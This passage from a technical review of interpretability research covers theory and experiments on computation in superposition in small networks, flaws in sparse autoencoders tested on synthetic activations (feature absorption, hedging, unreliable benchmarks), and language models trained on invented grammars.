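*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a task that is easier to analyse. The inputs are m features, each on (1) or off (0), with only a few on at once, and the network has to compute the AND of every pair. One neuron can compute one AND, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. With a separate neuron for each pair, 100 inputs would take 4,950 neurons.

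Their construction uses fewer neurons. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active when at least two inputs in its subset are on. The network reads the AND of A and B by averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

For a small case, suppose three neurons contain both A and B, and their subsets are {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, E}:

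| Inputs that are on | Neuron ABC | Neuron ABD | Neuron ABE | Average | Correct answer for A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| A, C, D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

If we count an average above 1/2 as "yes", only the last row is wrong. The first neuron can also help to compute A AND C and B AND C, and this reuse saves neurons. The errors come from other inputs that happen to share a neuron with A or B, so errors become more common as more inputs are on.

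A larger network makes the errors smaller. In a network with 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, where each neuron connects to each input with a probability of 0.1, about ten neurons connect to both inputs in any given pair, and about one of those ten also connects to any given third input. When two inputs are on, the output for their AND is 1. The output averages about 0.1 for an AND that involves just one of them and about 0.01 for an AND of two other inputs. The 1,000 neurons therefore approximate all 4,950 pairwise ANDs, although chance makes some much less accurate than the average.

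Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active inputs, a width of about log⁸ m divided by the square of the permitted error is enough to read every pairwise AND of m inputs to within that error. This width grows very slowly with m, but Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ m is already about 25 billion for a million inputs. With a permitted error of 0.1, the formula then gives more neurons than the roughly 500 billion pairs of inputs. A network might need far fewer neurons than this, but the theorem is mainly about growth and doesn't establish what a layer of realistic size can do.

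The inputs can also be in superposition, and the width then grows roughly as √m. When such layers are stacked, each passes its errors on to the next. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the computing layers with "error correction" layers, which push each feature's reading back towards 0 or 1. With these, a network about m^(2/3) wide can imitate a deep logical circuit of width m, as long as few features are on at each step.

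### The price of computing

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower limits on how many neurons a network needs to compute in superposition. Storing m′ features can take as few as about log m′ neurons if few features are active at once, but computing m′ features takes at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons. For a million features, ignoring constant factors, that is about 20 neurons for storage and 4,500 for computation.

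The proof works by counting tasks. Suppose a single network architecture must be able to compute any list of m′ ANDs, in any order, by changing only its weights. A given set of ANDs has m′! possible orders, and the weights must specify which one to use. This takes about log₂(m′!) bits, or roughly m′ log m′. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight stores a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least about m′ log m′. Therefore n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, even if the network is allowed to make some mistakes.

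Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this limit, with about √m′ log m′ neurons. It computes its ANDs exactly, so errors don't accumulate when layers are stacked.

Hänni and colleagues' network computes about m²/2 ANDs with roughly √m neurons, far fewer than the square root of the number of ANDs. This doesn't violate the limit because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the limit applies to a design that must handle a whole family of tasks. Computing the AND of every pair is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to record which ANDs to compute. A network that has learned many arbitrary facts is probably closer to Adler and Shavit's situation, since its weights must record which combinations matter.

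### Circuits that training finds

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Hänni and colleagues offer one reason for optimism: a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every AND readable. The readout for a pair of inputs adds the activations of neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the activations of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. When both inputs are on, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite signs partly cancel. The first group is then more active on average after the ReLU, and the difference reveals the AND.

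The random layer has not learned to compute anything, so a similar result in a trained model needs careful interpretation. A researcher might train a simple classifier on a layer's activations and find that it can detect "A and B", even though no later part of the model uses that information.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. In the standard experiment, the network had 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, three of which were on at a time. Training gave equal total weight to pairs with neither input on, pairs with one on and pairs with both on, because otherwise the many pairs whose AND is zero would have dominated.

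The trained network did use shared neurons, but in a different way from the sparse construction. In Hänni and colleagues' design, each neuron ignores most inputs. In the trained network, every neuron responded to every input, with one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups: both weights positive (group A), only the first positive (B₁), only the second positive (B₂), and both negative (C). With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on, the combination

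4(A + C − B₁ − B₂)

is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. For example, if both are on, a neuron in group A outputs 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25, and the other groups output nothing. Other active inputs add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over many neurons in each group.

Newgas estimates that the noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of neurons in this dense circuit, but only to roughly the square root of that number in the sparse construction. Dense weights therefore work better when very few inputs are on. With about ten or more active inputs, the networks began to learn much cruder solutions. Shi and colleagues describe a different outcome in two-layer networks trained on particular lists of ANDs, where Micah Adler and others found signs of separate "channels" for different outputs, a technique that Adler and Shavit had used in their proof. So training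 can find shared circuits, but proving that one kind of circuit works isn't enough to predict which kind training will find.

### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, wanted a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. They trained a network with 50 neurons to compute

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

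for 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1. The network first writes each feature along a fixed random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection carries this representation past the neurons and adds it to their output, so it should supply the xᵢ part of the answer. The neurons then only have to supply 100 ReLU functions.

The obvious baseline uses each of the 50 neurons to compute one function and ignores the other 50 functions. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, because half of its values are negative and need no output, and the squares of the rest average 1/3. Averaged over all 100 features, the loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network had a lower loss and seemed to treat all the features alike, as if it were computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues called the solution "compressed computation"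 because they suspected it might depend less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular but not exactly so, and a typical overlap is about 1/√1000, or 0.03. When the network reads the features back, each one therefore comes with a small amount of all the others. If W_E is the grid of random directions, the residual connection delivers (I − M)x instead of x, where I is the identity matrix and

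M = I − W_EᵀW_E

The neurons have to make up the difference. Their real target is

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

so the set-up had accidentally added a mixture of the other features to every answer.

The baseline is probably easier to beat on the messier target because M strengthens some combinations of inputs in the target and weakens others. Fifty neurons can then concentrate on the 50 strongest combinations and lose little by neglecting the weak ones. With M = 0, all combinations are equally strong, so the network gains nothing by favoring some over others. The trained weights fit this explanation, since the neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions that M strengthens. But Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out the mechanism. A network they built by hand from M alone also beat the baseline, but by less than the trained one.

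Their experiments provide strong evidence that the mixing causes the advantage on sparse inputs. The advantage disappeared when they set M to zero and came back when they replaced M with random numbers. It grew as they increased the typical size of those numbers from 0 to about 0.03, then shrank as they continued to 0.08.

They also tested whether the mixing merely helps training find a shared circuit that would then work without it. They took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on clean targets, and its loss went straight back to the baseline. Shi and colleagues note that the published curves come from single runs, without error bars. Repeating the runs would be useful, but the algebra doesn't depend on them, and the different tests agree.

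### Changing the loss

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, July 2026) removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x). The network again had 50 neurons, and each of the 100 features was active 2% of the time. Stefan Heimersheim had also worked on both earlier papers.

When trained on squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. When the researchers trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, all 100 features had nearly the same error. They measured unevenness as the standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean, which is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half share the same error. This ratio was 0.999 with squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for every exponent they tried from 2.5 to 8.

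The network encoded each feature as a combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron was used by 10 to 12 features. The weights from a feature to its own neurons averaged 0.34, and its weights to the other neurons were about −0.02. To test whether the choice of neurons identifies a feature, the researchers moved the activations produced by one feature onto another feature's neurons. The strongest output switched to the second feature for every pair they tested. When they replaced all the weights with a formula that used three adjustable numbers and the list of which neurons belong to which feature, the loss rose by only 13%.

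This is much better evidence than a low loss alone. The code also resembles the random subsets that Hänni and colleagues use, although the network computes continuous values rather than ANDs.

A rough calculation shows that the change of loss matters a great deal. Suppose one feature is active with a value of 1. A network that handles only half the features has an error of 0 or 1, so its squared error averages 1/2. The shared code outputs about 81% of the correct value, an error of 0.19, and produces small false readings on the other 99 outputs. The squares of these false readings add up to about 0.66, which brings the total squared error to about 0.7. Scaling the outputs down would reduce the total to 1/2 at best, so squared error does not favor sharing. With fourth powers, a typical false reading of 0.08 adds only about 0.00004 to the loss, while an ignored feature still adds 1.

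The trained network's loss was 28 times lower than the baseline's when measured by the fourth power of the error, but it would probably be slightly higher when measured by squared error. A shared code is therefore best only if a few large errors are much worse than many small ones. Language models train on a different loss, based on the probability they give to the correct next token, so we can't infer from this experiment which solution they would reach.

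### Interference weights

Shared neurons also complicate the study of circuits, the chains of features and connections that produce a model's behaviour. Even with a complete list of a model's features, a researcher would need to know which ones influence which. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, that superposition creates many spurious connections between features.

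In the original toy model, for example, an ideal network would connect each input to its matching output with strength 1 and have no other connections. When five features form a pentagon, the overlaps between their directions also connect each input to the other four outputs. These extra connections are interference weights. They affect the network's output only by adding errors, and a larger network with room for every feature would not have them.

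Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a toy network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The useful connections were strongly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic's researchers had seen a similar pattern in 2023 when they compared two one-layer language models. Olah and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that real models have interference weights too.

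In this simple network the useful connections are larger than the spurious ones, so one could find them by discarding the small connections. In the 2023 language model, this would not have worked for one feature that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text, because the feature's useful and spurious connections overlapped in size. The researchers reproduced the overlap with a second toy network that had to compute a more complicated function of its inputs.

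A more reliable test is to remove a connection and see whether the loss rises. But ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections, far too many to test one at a time. Olah and colleagues propose estimates that need less computation, such as a connection's average effect, and use toy networks to check them against the full test. They ask readers to treat their note as preliminary and to have low confidence in its claims. Its evidence consists of similar-looking plots, and nobody has yet separated the useful connections from the spurious ones throughout a large model.

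### Signs in language models

No one has counted the functions that a layer of a language model computes and compared that number with its neuron count. The closest observation may be in the 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and others, where three Pythia neurons together picked out a compound word. A compound word is in effect an AND of its parts, and Hänni and colleagues' network also recovers an AND by adding up several imperfect neurons. The resemblance is suggestive, but a few examples don't show that a layer computes more ANDs than it has neurons.

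Another approach is to look for error correction, which Hänni and colleagues' deep networks need. A network that corrects errors should suppress small disturbances but still respond to real features. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested six open language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They pushed an early layer's activations in a chosen direction and measured how far they had to push before activations near the end of the model changed substantially. To find directions likely to be features, they compared pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

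They then compared pushes along one such direction with pushes along a mixture of two. Let a and b be the two parts of a push, each divided by the amount needed to get a response in that direction alone. The researchers found the exponent q for which

a^q + b^q = 1

best describes the pushes that are just large enough. If q is 2, a mixture works as well as a pure direction. If q is larger, the model is more sensitive to the pure directions than to mixtures of them, as error correction requires.

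In Gemma-2-9B, the median q was 2.30 for directions from prompt pairs and 2.19 for common sparse autoencoder directions. It was about 2 for three kinds of control, including random directions. The result for prompt pairs held in all six models and across different layers, target response sizes and types of text. Gradually rotating the directions away from the supposed features brought q back down to 2.

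The effect is small. At q = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push about 5% larger than a pure direction does. The true effect could be larger, because directions from prompt pairs only approximate a model's features. In a toy network built to remove noise, whose features the researchers knew, q was 3 to 3.4 for the exact feature directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for moderately inaccurate ones.

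Error correction is one possible explanation, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that models may instead have learned to be robust, or may pull unusual activations back towards the ones they normally produce, without treating individual features specially. In preliminary experiments, they also found directions with a high q that didn't otherwise behave like features.

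## What has synthetic data shown about sparse autoencoders?

Nobody knows which features a language model actually has, so researchers have to evaluate a sparse autoencoder (SAE) indirectly, for example by testing whether a short description of a direction predicts when it will be active. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature can have a good description even if the network doesn't use it.

With synthetic activations, an experimenter can test directly whether an SAE finds the true feature directions. The experimenter chooses a direction for each feature, makes each activation by adding up the directions of the active features, trains the SAE on these activations, and counts how many of the chosen directions it has found.

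Each entry on an SAE's list is called a latent. An encoder decides how active each latent is, and a decoder holds the direction that each latent contributes. For an activation a, the SAE computes

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

where f lists the activities of the latents, σ is a ReLU or something similar, and the b terms are biases. A standard SAE trains to minimise

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

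The loss used to train an SAE has two terms. The first is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total activity of the latents, which keeps most of them at zero. Both terms can cause an SAE to learn features that differ from the true ones.

### A latent for animals that ignores dogs

Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. Every dog is an animal, so "dog" is never active without "animal". We would like the SAE to have one latent for each, but it can lower its penalty by merging the two directions into its "dog" latent:

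| Input | Separate latents: animal, dog | Total activity | Merged latents: animal, dog + animal | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct every input exactly. If 25% of inputs contain an animal and 5% contain a dog, merging cuts the average activity from 0.30 to 0.27. The encoder can keep the "animal" latent inactive on dogs just by subtracting the dog direction from the animal direction. A researcher who looks at the inputs that activate this latent will see cats, horses and birds, label it "animal", and have no reason to suspect that dogs are missing.

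Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem feature absorption. They first noticed it in a real language model, then built a toy model to explain it. The toy has four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE found all four. When one feature could only be active together with another, the SAE merged them as in the table. In a follow-up post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the merged latent has an activity of 1.42, about √2. If the parent feature's strength varies slightly, its latent sometimes stays weakly active instead of turning off.

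The original case came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that DeepMind trained on the open Gemma 2 models. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one latent responded to words that start with S. It did not activate on "short", although the model can spell that word, and a latent for variants of "short" was active instead. The S component of the "short" latent's direction is about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the latent was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Switching it off made no significant difference when the researchers removed the S component first.

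They then looked for the same pattern across all 26 letters and found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma-2-2B and a few they had trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, as one would expect if the sparsity penalty causes it. The toy explanation therefore carried over to these small open models. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent replaces it. Absorption would be a serious problem for anyone using a "deception" latent to detect deception, because the latent could miss particular kinds of deception without any sign of a fault.

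### Cures that worked only in the toy

Absorption requires the encoder to differ from the decoder, because the "animal" latent has to write the animal direction while reading a different one. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* therefore suggests tying the encoder and decoder so that each latent reads and writes along the same direction. This eliminated absorption in the toy model, even when the features overlapped.

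Tied SAEs did not work as well on Gemma-2-2B, where they still had mixed latents. *Broken Latents*, a later post, attributes the difference to the original toy model unrealistically having exactly as many latents as features. The new toy model had 20 features and only five latents. A parent feature without its own latent then leaked into the latents of its two children. The post also proposes penalising a latent for overlapping with inputs that activate it only weakly. This produced clean latents in the toy model, but the researchers struggled to make it work on language models. They suspect that real latents lack the toy model's clear gap between strong and weak activity.

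The leak in the second toy comes from the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) study the simplest version, an SAE with a single latent. Suppose 30% of inputs contain only "animal" and 10% contain both "animal" and "dog". If the latent points only along "animal", it never reconstructs "dog", and the average squared error is 0.10. Adding about 0.3 of the "dog" direction lowers the error to 0.07, but the latent then no longer matches any true feature. This mixing, called hedging, doesn't require a strict hierarchy and can arise from ordinary correlation between features.

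To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents contained parts of features that the new latents now represented, they should lose those parts. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the old latents shifted along the new latents' directions by more than chance would explain. The effect was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536.

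Absorption gets worse as an SAE gets wider and hedging gets worse as it gets narrower, so changing the width alone can't reduce both. Matryoshka SAEs train nested sets of latents, and each set must reconstruct the activation on its own. This reduces absorption but increases hedging in the small inner sets. In another toy model, giving the inner set a weight of 0.25 in the loss made the two distortions roughly cancel. A similar reweighting improved several but not all scores on Gemma-2-2B.

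### The right answer by the wrong route

Sparsity can also distort an account of what a model computes. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so that researchers can study its latents in place of the layer's neurons. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) tests whether a transcoder computes its output in the same way as the layer it replaces. His toy layer computes the absolute value of each input with two neurons, as Elhage and colleagues' network did when it had enough neurons, and a transcoder trained on ordinary sparse data recovers this solution. Olah then made one input, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for about 5% of the data. The transcoder gained a latent that responds to that input and produces the whole answer, which lets it use one active latent instead of three. The transcoder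 has memorised the repeated input, while the original layer treats it like any other.

The true layer and the memorising latent agree on the repeated input but differ nearby. For example, a latent that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds the result to the first three outputs correctly gives 1, 1, 1 when all three inputs are 1. If x₁ rises to 1.1, the true layer outputs 1.1, 1, 1, but the latent gives 1.1, 1.1, 1.1. Olah proposes penalising the transcoder when its outputs respond differently from the layer's to small changes in the input. In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorising latent. He expects that superposition would make an exact match undesirable in a real model, and asks readers to treat the note as preliminary. The note doesn't show how often transcoders for language models memorise in this way.

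### A larger benchmark

These toys have at most a few dozen features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, February 2026) uses a much larger set of synthetic activations, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Feature directions are random but nearly perpendicular. Feature frequencies follow a Zipfian curve, like the frequencies of words, so a few features are active in up to 40% of samples and most are rare. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which a child can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Random correlations also link features outside these families. About 34 features are active at a time. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

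Since the experimenters know the features, they can measure how closely the latents' directions match them, and how well each latent's activity predicts when its feature is active. For the second they use the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The benchmark reproduces five patterns that researchers had already seen in SAEs for language models:

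- Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents, although they reconstruct activations relatively poorly.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct activations best but have poor latents.
- SAE latents are worse detectors than probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples. The best SAE had an F1 of about 0.88, against 0.97 for probes.
- Allowing more latents to be active at once catches more true cases but causes more false alarms.
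- BatchTopK SAEs, which cap the average number of active latents, and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent, perform almost equally well.

Matching these patterns makes the benchmark more credible, but they were known in advance. Predicting a new one would be stronger evidence.

The benchmark also suggests why Matching Pursuit SAEs behave oddly. These SAEs have no separate encoder. They pick the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat the search on the remainder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, the other SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better, but their latents matched the true features less well. The search apparently uses accidental overlaps between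 directions to account for the remainder. In a language model, researchers would have seen only the better reconstruction, because they cannot set the amount of overlap or check the latents against true features.

### What a pass or a fail is worth

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test. SAEs rely on the assumption that activations are sums of feature directions with few features active at once, which is true by construction in this benchmark. In a real model, the assumption may be false and other difficulties may arise, so a method that fails the benchmark is unlikely to work there, and one that passes may still fail. Tied SAEs, for example, passed their first toy test but then had problems on Gemma-2-2B.

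An SAE's failure on synthetic data suggests it would also fail on a real model only if the synthetic data is easier in every respect that matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the features in their benchmark overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If real models have far fewer features, the benchmark is harder in this respect, and an SAE that fails only because of the overlap might do better on a real model.

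In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a test that looks easier still. They used 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active latents, 20. They counted a feature as found if its cosine similarity with some latent was above 0.8. When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found three. TopK, which caps the number of active latents on every input instead of on average, found 99.9% of the features. This shows that the data held enough information to identify them.

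In a more realistic version, some features were active in about 6% of samples and others only a few times in a million. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This set-up is more crowded than SynthSAEBench, since two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1 in its 100 dimensions, compared with 0.04 in SynthSAEBench's 768. We therefore can't use these percentages to estimate how many features an SAE misses in a language model, but they show that good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the features.

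Korznikov and colleagues also tried the same four kinds of SAE on SynthSAEBench. TopK again came first, and Matryoshka came last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka to be the best of the kinds they tested, but they had not tested TopK, and the two teams trained and scored their SAEs differently. Rankings on synthetic data evidently depend on such choices.

### Random directions that score well

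Korznikov and colleagues checked whether common tests other than reconstruction can show that an SAE has found the features of a language model. They compared normal SAEs with three versions that they had prevented from learning properly. One had a frozen decoder, so its directions stayed random. A second had a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A third had a frozen encoder, so what each latent responded to stayed random.

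For BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the scores were:

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well a few latents can detect a concept such as the language of a text, and guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing changes latents to make the model answer, say, that Paris is in Japan, and checks that its other answers about Paris stay the same. In a fourth test, which measures interpretability, one language model describes each latent and another uses the description to predict when the latent is active. The trained SAE scored 0.90 on this test and the soft-frozen one scored 0.87.

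Trained SAEs scored 0.90 on interpretability, 0.72 on probing and 0.72 on causal editing. The best baseline for each test scored 0.87, 0.69 and 0.73, though no single baseline achieved all three. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature, which leaves plenty of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate only that a direction has essentially no chance of reaching 0.8 with a given feature by luck. A stricter limit of 0.95 lowers the reachable similarity to about 0.3, and the SAE still scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on causal editing. The fully frozen decoder, which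 is the cleaner comparison, did well on probing but clearly worse on causal editing.

Heap and colleagues had found readable directions in language models with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues used a fully trained language model and made only the SAE partly random, but the lesson for evaluation is similar. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs.

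TopK's advantage also seemed to disappear on Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen versions again scored close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its success on synthetic data was an artifact of the simple set-up. They may be right, but their evidence comes from the same tests they had just shown to be unreliable, which might fail to detect that TopK finds more true features than the other kinds.

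### Testing the tests

Synthetic data can also show whether a test measures the right thing. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, scored them on imitations of the SAEBench tests, and compared those scores with how well the SAEs had recovered the true features. He also included a perfect "oracle" built from the true directions and given the exact activity of each feature.

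Two tests did badly. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a probe trained on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the experimenter switches off the gender latents. With the usual ten latents switched off, it ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 switched off, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Targeted Probe Perturbation checks whether switching off the latents for one class, such as a profession, harms the detection of that class alone. At its usual setting, its scores barely correlated with how closely the latents matched the true features.

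These failures also occur with a real language model. On Gemma-2-2B, the scores for Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal both fell during training when the tests switched off 500 latents, which would imply that SAEs get worse as they learn. The audit also weakens part of the evidence for reweighting Matryoshka SAEs. Targeted Probe Perturbation had favoured a moderate weight for the inner sets and Spurious Correlation Removal a higher one, which puzzled the researchers at the time. The gains they found on probing are more credible.

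The most reliable test was a version of probing with 113 datasets instead of the usual five. It gave nearly the same score when Chanin repeated it on the same SAE, but even this version separated SAEs with similar designs poorly. Probing scores also approach their maximum early. On the synthetic data, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks at the usual setting, while the average similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't check the interpretability and causal editing tests against known features, because both need real language.

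### Does the data assume the answer?

The synthetic data are built on the linear picture of features that SAEs are supposed to test, but real activations may not be sums of separate directions. For example, the circle of weekdays and the curve of character counts both need several dimensions to represent one ordered quantity. A perfect score on SynthSAEBench would not show whether an SAE can describe such shapes.

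Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that assuming linear features makes the negative results stronger. People often explain the poor performance of SAEs on language models by suggesting that the models don't represent features linearly. In SynthSAEBench the features are exactly linear and still no SAE recovers them perfectly, so the methods must have faults of their own.

This is a good reply, but they go further and attribute the bottleneck to the SAEs and their training rather than to the assumption that features are linear. The experiment can't establish that, because in real models the SAEs and the assumption could both be at fault. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly those features are correlated, or what other structure the benchmark leaves out. They suggest building synthetic data on other assumptions, such as features that lie along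 curves, and checking which version makes SAEs train most like they do on real language models.

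## What do language models trained on invented text reveal about real ones?

Researchers use synthetic activations to test tools for studying networks. To study the networks themselves, they can train an ordinary language model on invented text, so that they know every rule and fact the model could have learned.

The largest project of this kind is "Physics of Language Models", a series of papers that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu began at Meta in 2023, several of them with Yuanzhi Li. The papers study one skill at a time, such as grammar, recall or multi-step reasoning. Allen-Zhu has said the aim is to find universal laws of language models.

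One argument for training on invented text is that affordable experiments on real text are too noisy to compare model designs reliably. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a common budget for academic studies. Changing only the random seed changed scores by up to 4 percentage points on one standard benchmark and up to 9 on another, so a 2-point gain for a new design may be due to chance.

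Some skills didn't appear at all. The models read three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and had to give Bob's birth year. They did no better than guessing, so the experiment couldn't show which design is best for reasoning.

Invented text also rules out contamination, because the internet contains no questions about people invented for an experiment. A model that correctly gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, by contrast, may have learned it from a biography or from that exact question online.

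### A language with three words

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing each symbol with a few others, starting from a root symbol and continuing until only words are left. In Part 1, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented grammars with seven levels. The hardest has three words, written 1, 2 and 3. The symbol 9 can become "1 1", "3 3" or "1 2 1", and 8 can become "1 2", so a reader who sees "1 2 1" can't tell whether it is a complete 9 or an 8 followed by the start of something else. Sentences run to hundreds of words, and this kind of ambiguity often remains until much later in the sentence.

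Networks the size of GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters) learned to complete these sentences correctly most of the time. To test whether they had also learned the structure, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes to predict, from the last layer, which higher-level symbols each word belonged to. When the network used a modern method of encoding word positions, the probes were right essentially 100% of the time at the level just above the words and 93% to 98% of the time at the next four levels. On a network with random weights, they were right between 45% and 71% of the time. The training text contained none of these symbols, so the trained network had learned most of the structure from the sentences alone.

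The standard way to parse such a sentence is dynamic programming. The algorithm records which symbol each short stretch of words could represent, then combines neighbouring stretches into longer ones. Allen-Zhu and Li found signs of both steps. The network stored a phrase's symbol at the phrase's last word, and attention ran mostly between the ends of neighbouring phrases, even after the researchers subtracted the usual effect of distance. They conclude that the network does something like dynamic programming. They acknowledge that this description is loose, because a vast number of procedures would fit it. A probe can also find information the network never uses.

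Researchers had already used probes to find traces of English parse trees in BERT, an earlier language model, so the general result is consistent with work on real text. But English may not require such an elaborate procedure. Allen-Zhu and Li extracted a grammar from a collection of parsed English sentences, and networks with only about 100,000 parameters learned it well. They chose harder grammars because English was too easy for their purpose.

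A secondary finding of Part 1 is easier to compare with real models. Networks trained only on perfect sentences performed poorly when the beginning of a sentence contained errors. Adding errors to a tenth of the training data helped a great deal, but the networks then learned to switch between making mistakes and avoiding them, depending on the preceding text. Allen-Zhu and Li observed the same switching in Llama and in a version of GPT-3.

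### A grammar simple enough to solve

These experiments show what networks learn, but not how much data they need. Exact calculations are difficult for general grammars, as Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*. Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and others therefore use a simplified family of grammars called the random hierarchy model. In its basic version, each symbol has m equally likely rewrites, which the experimenter picks at random. Each rewrite consists of s symbols from the level below, and no two symbols share a rewrite, so the grammar is unambiguous.

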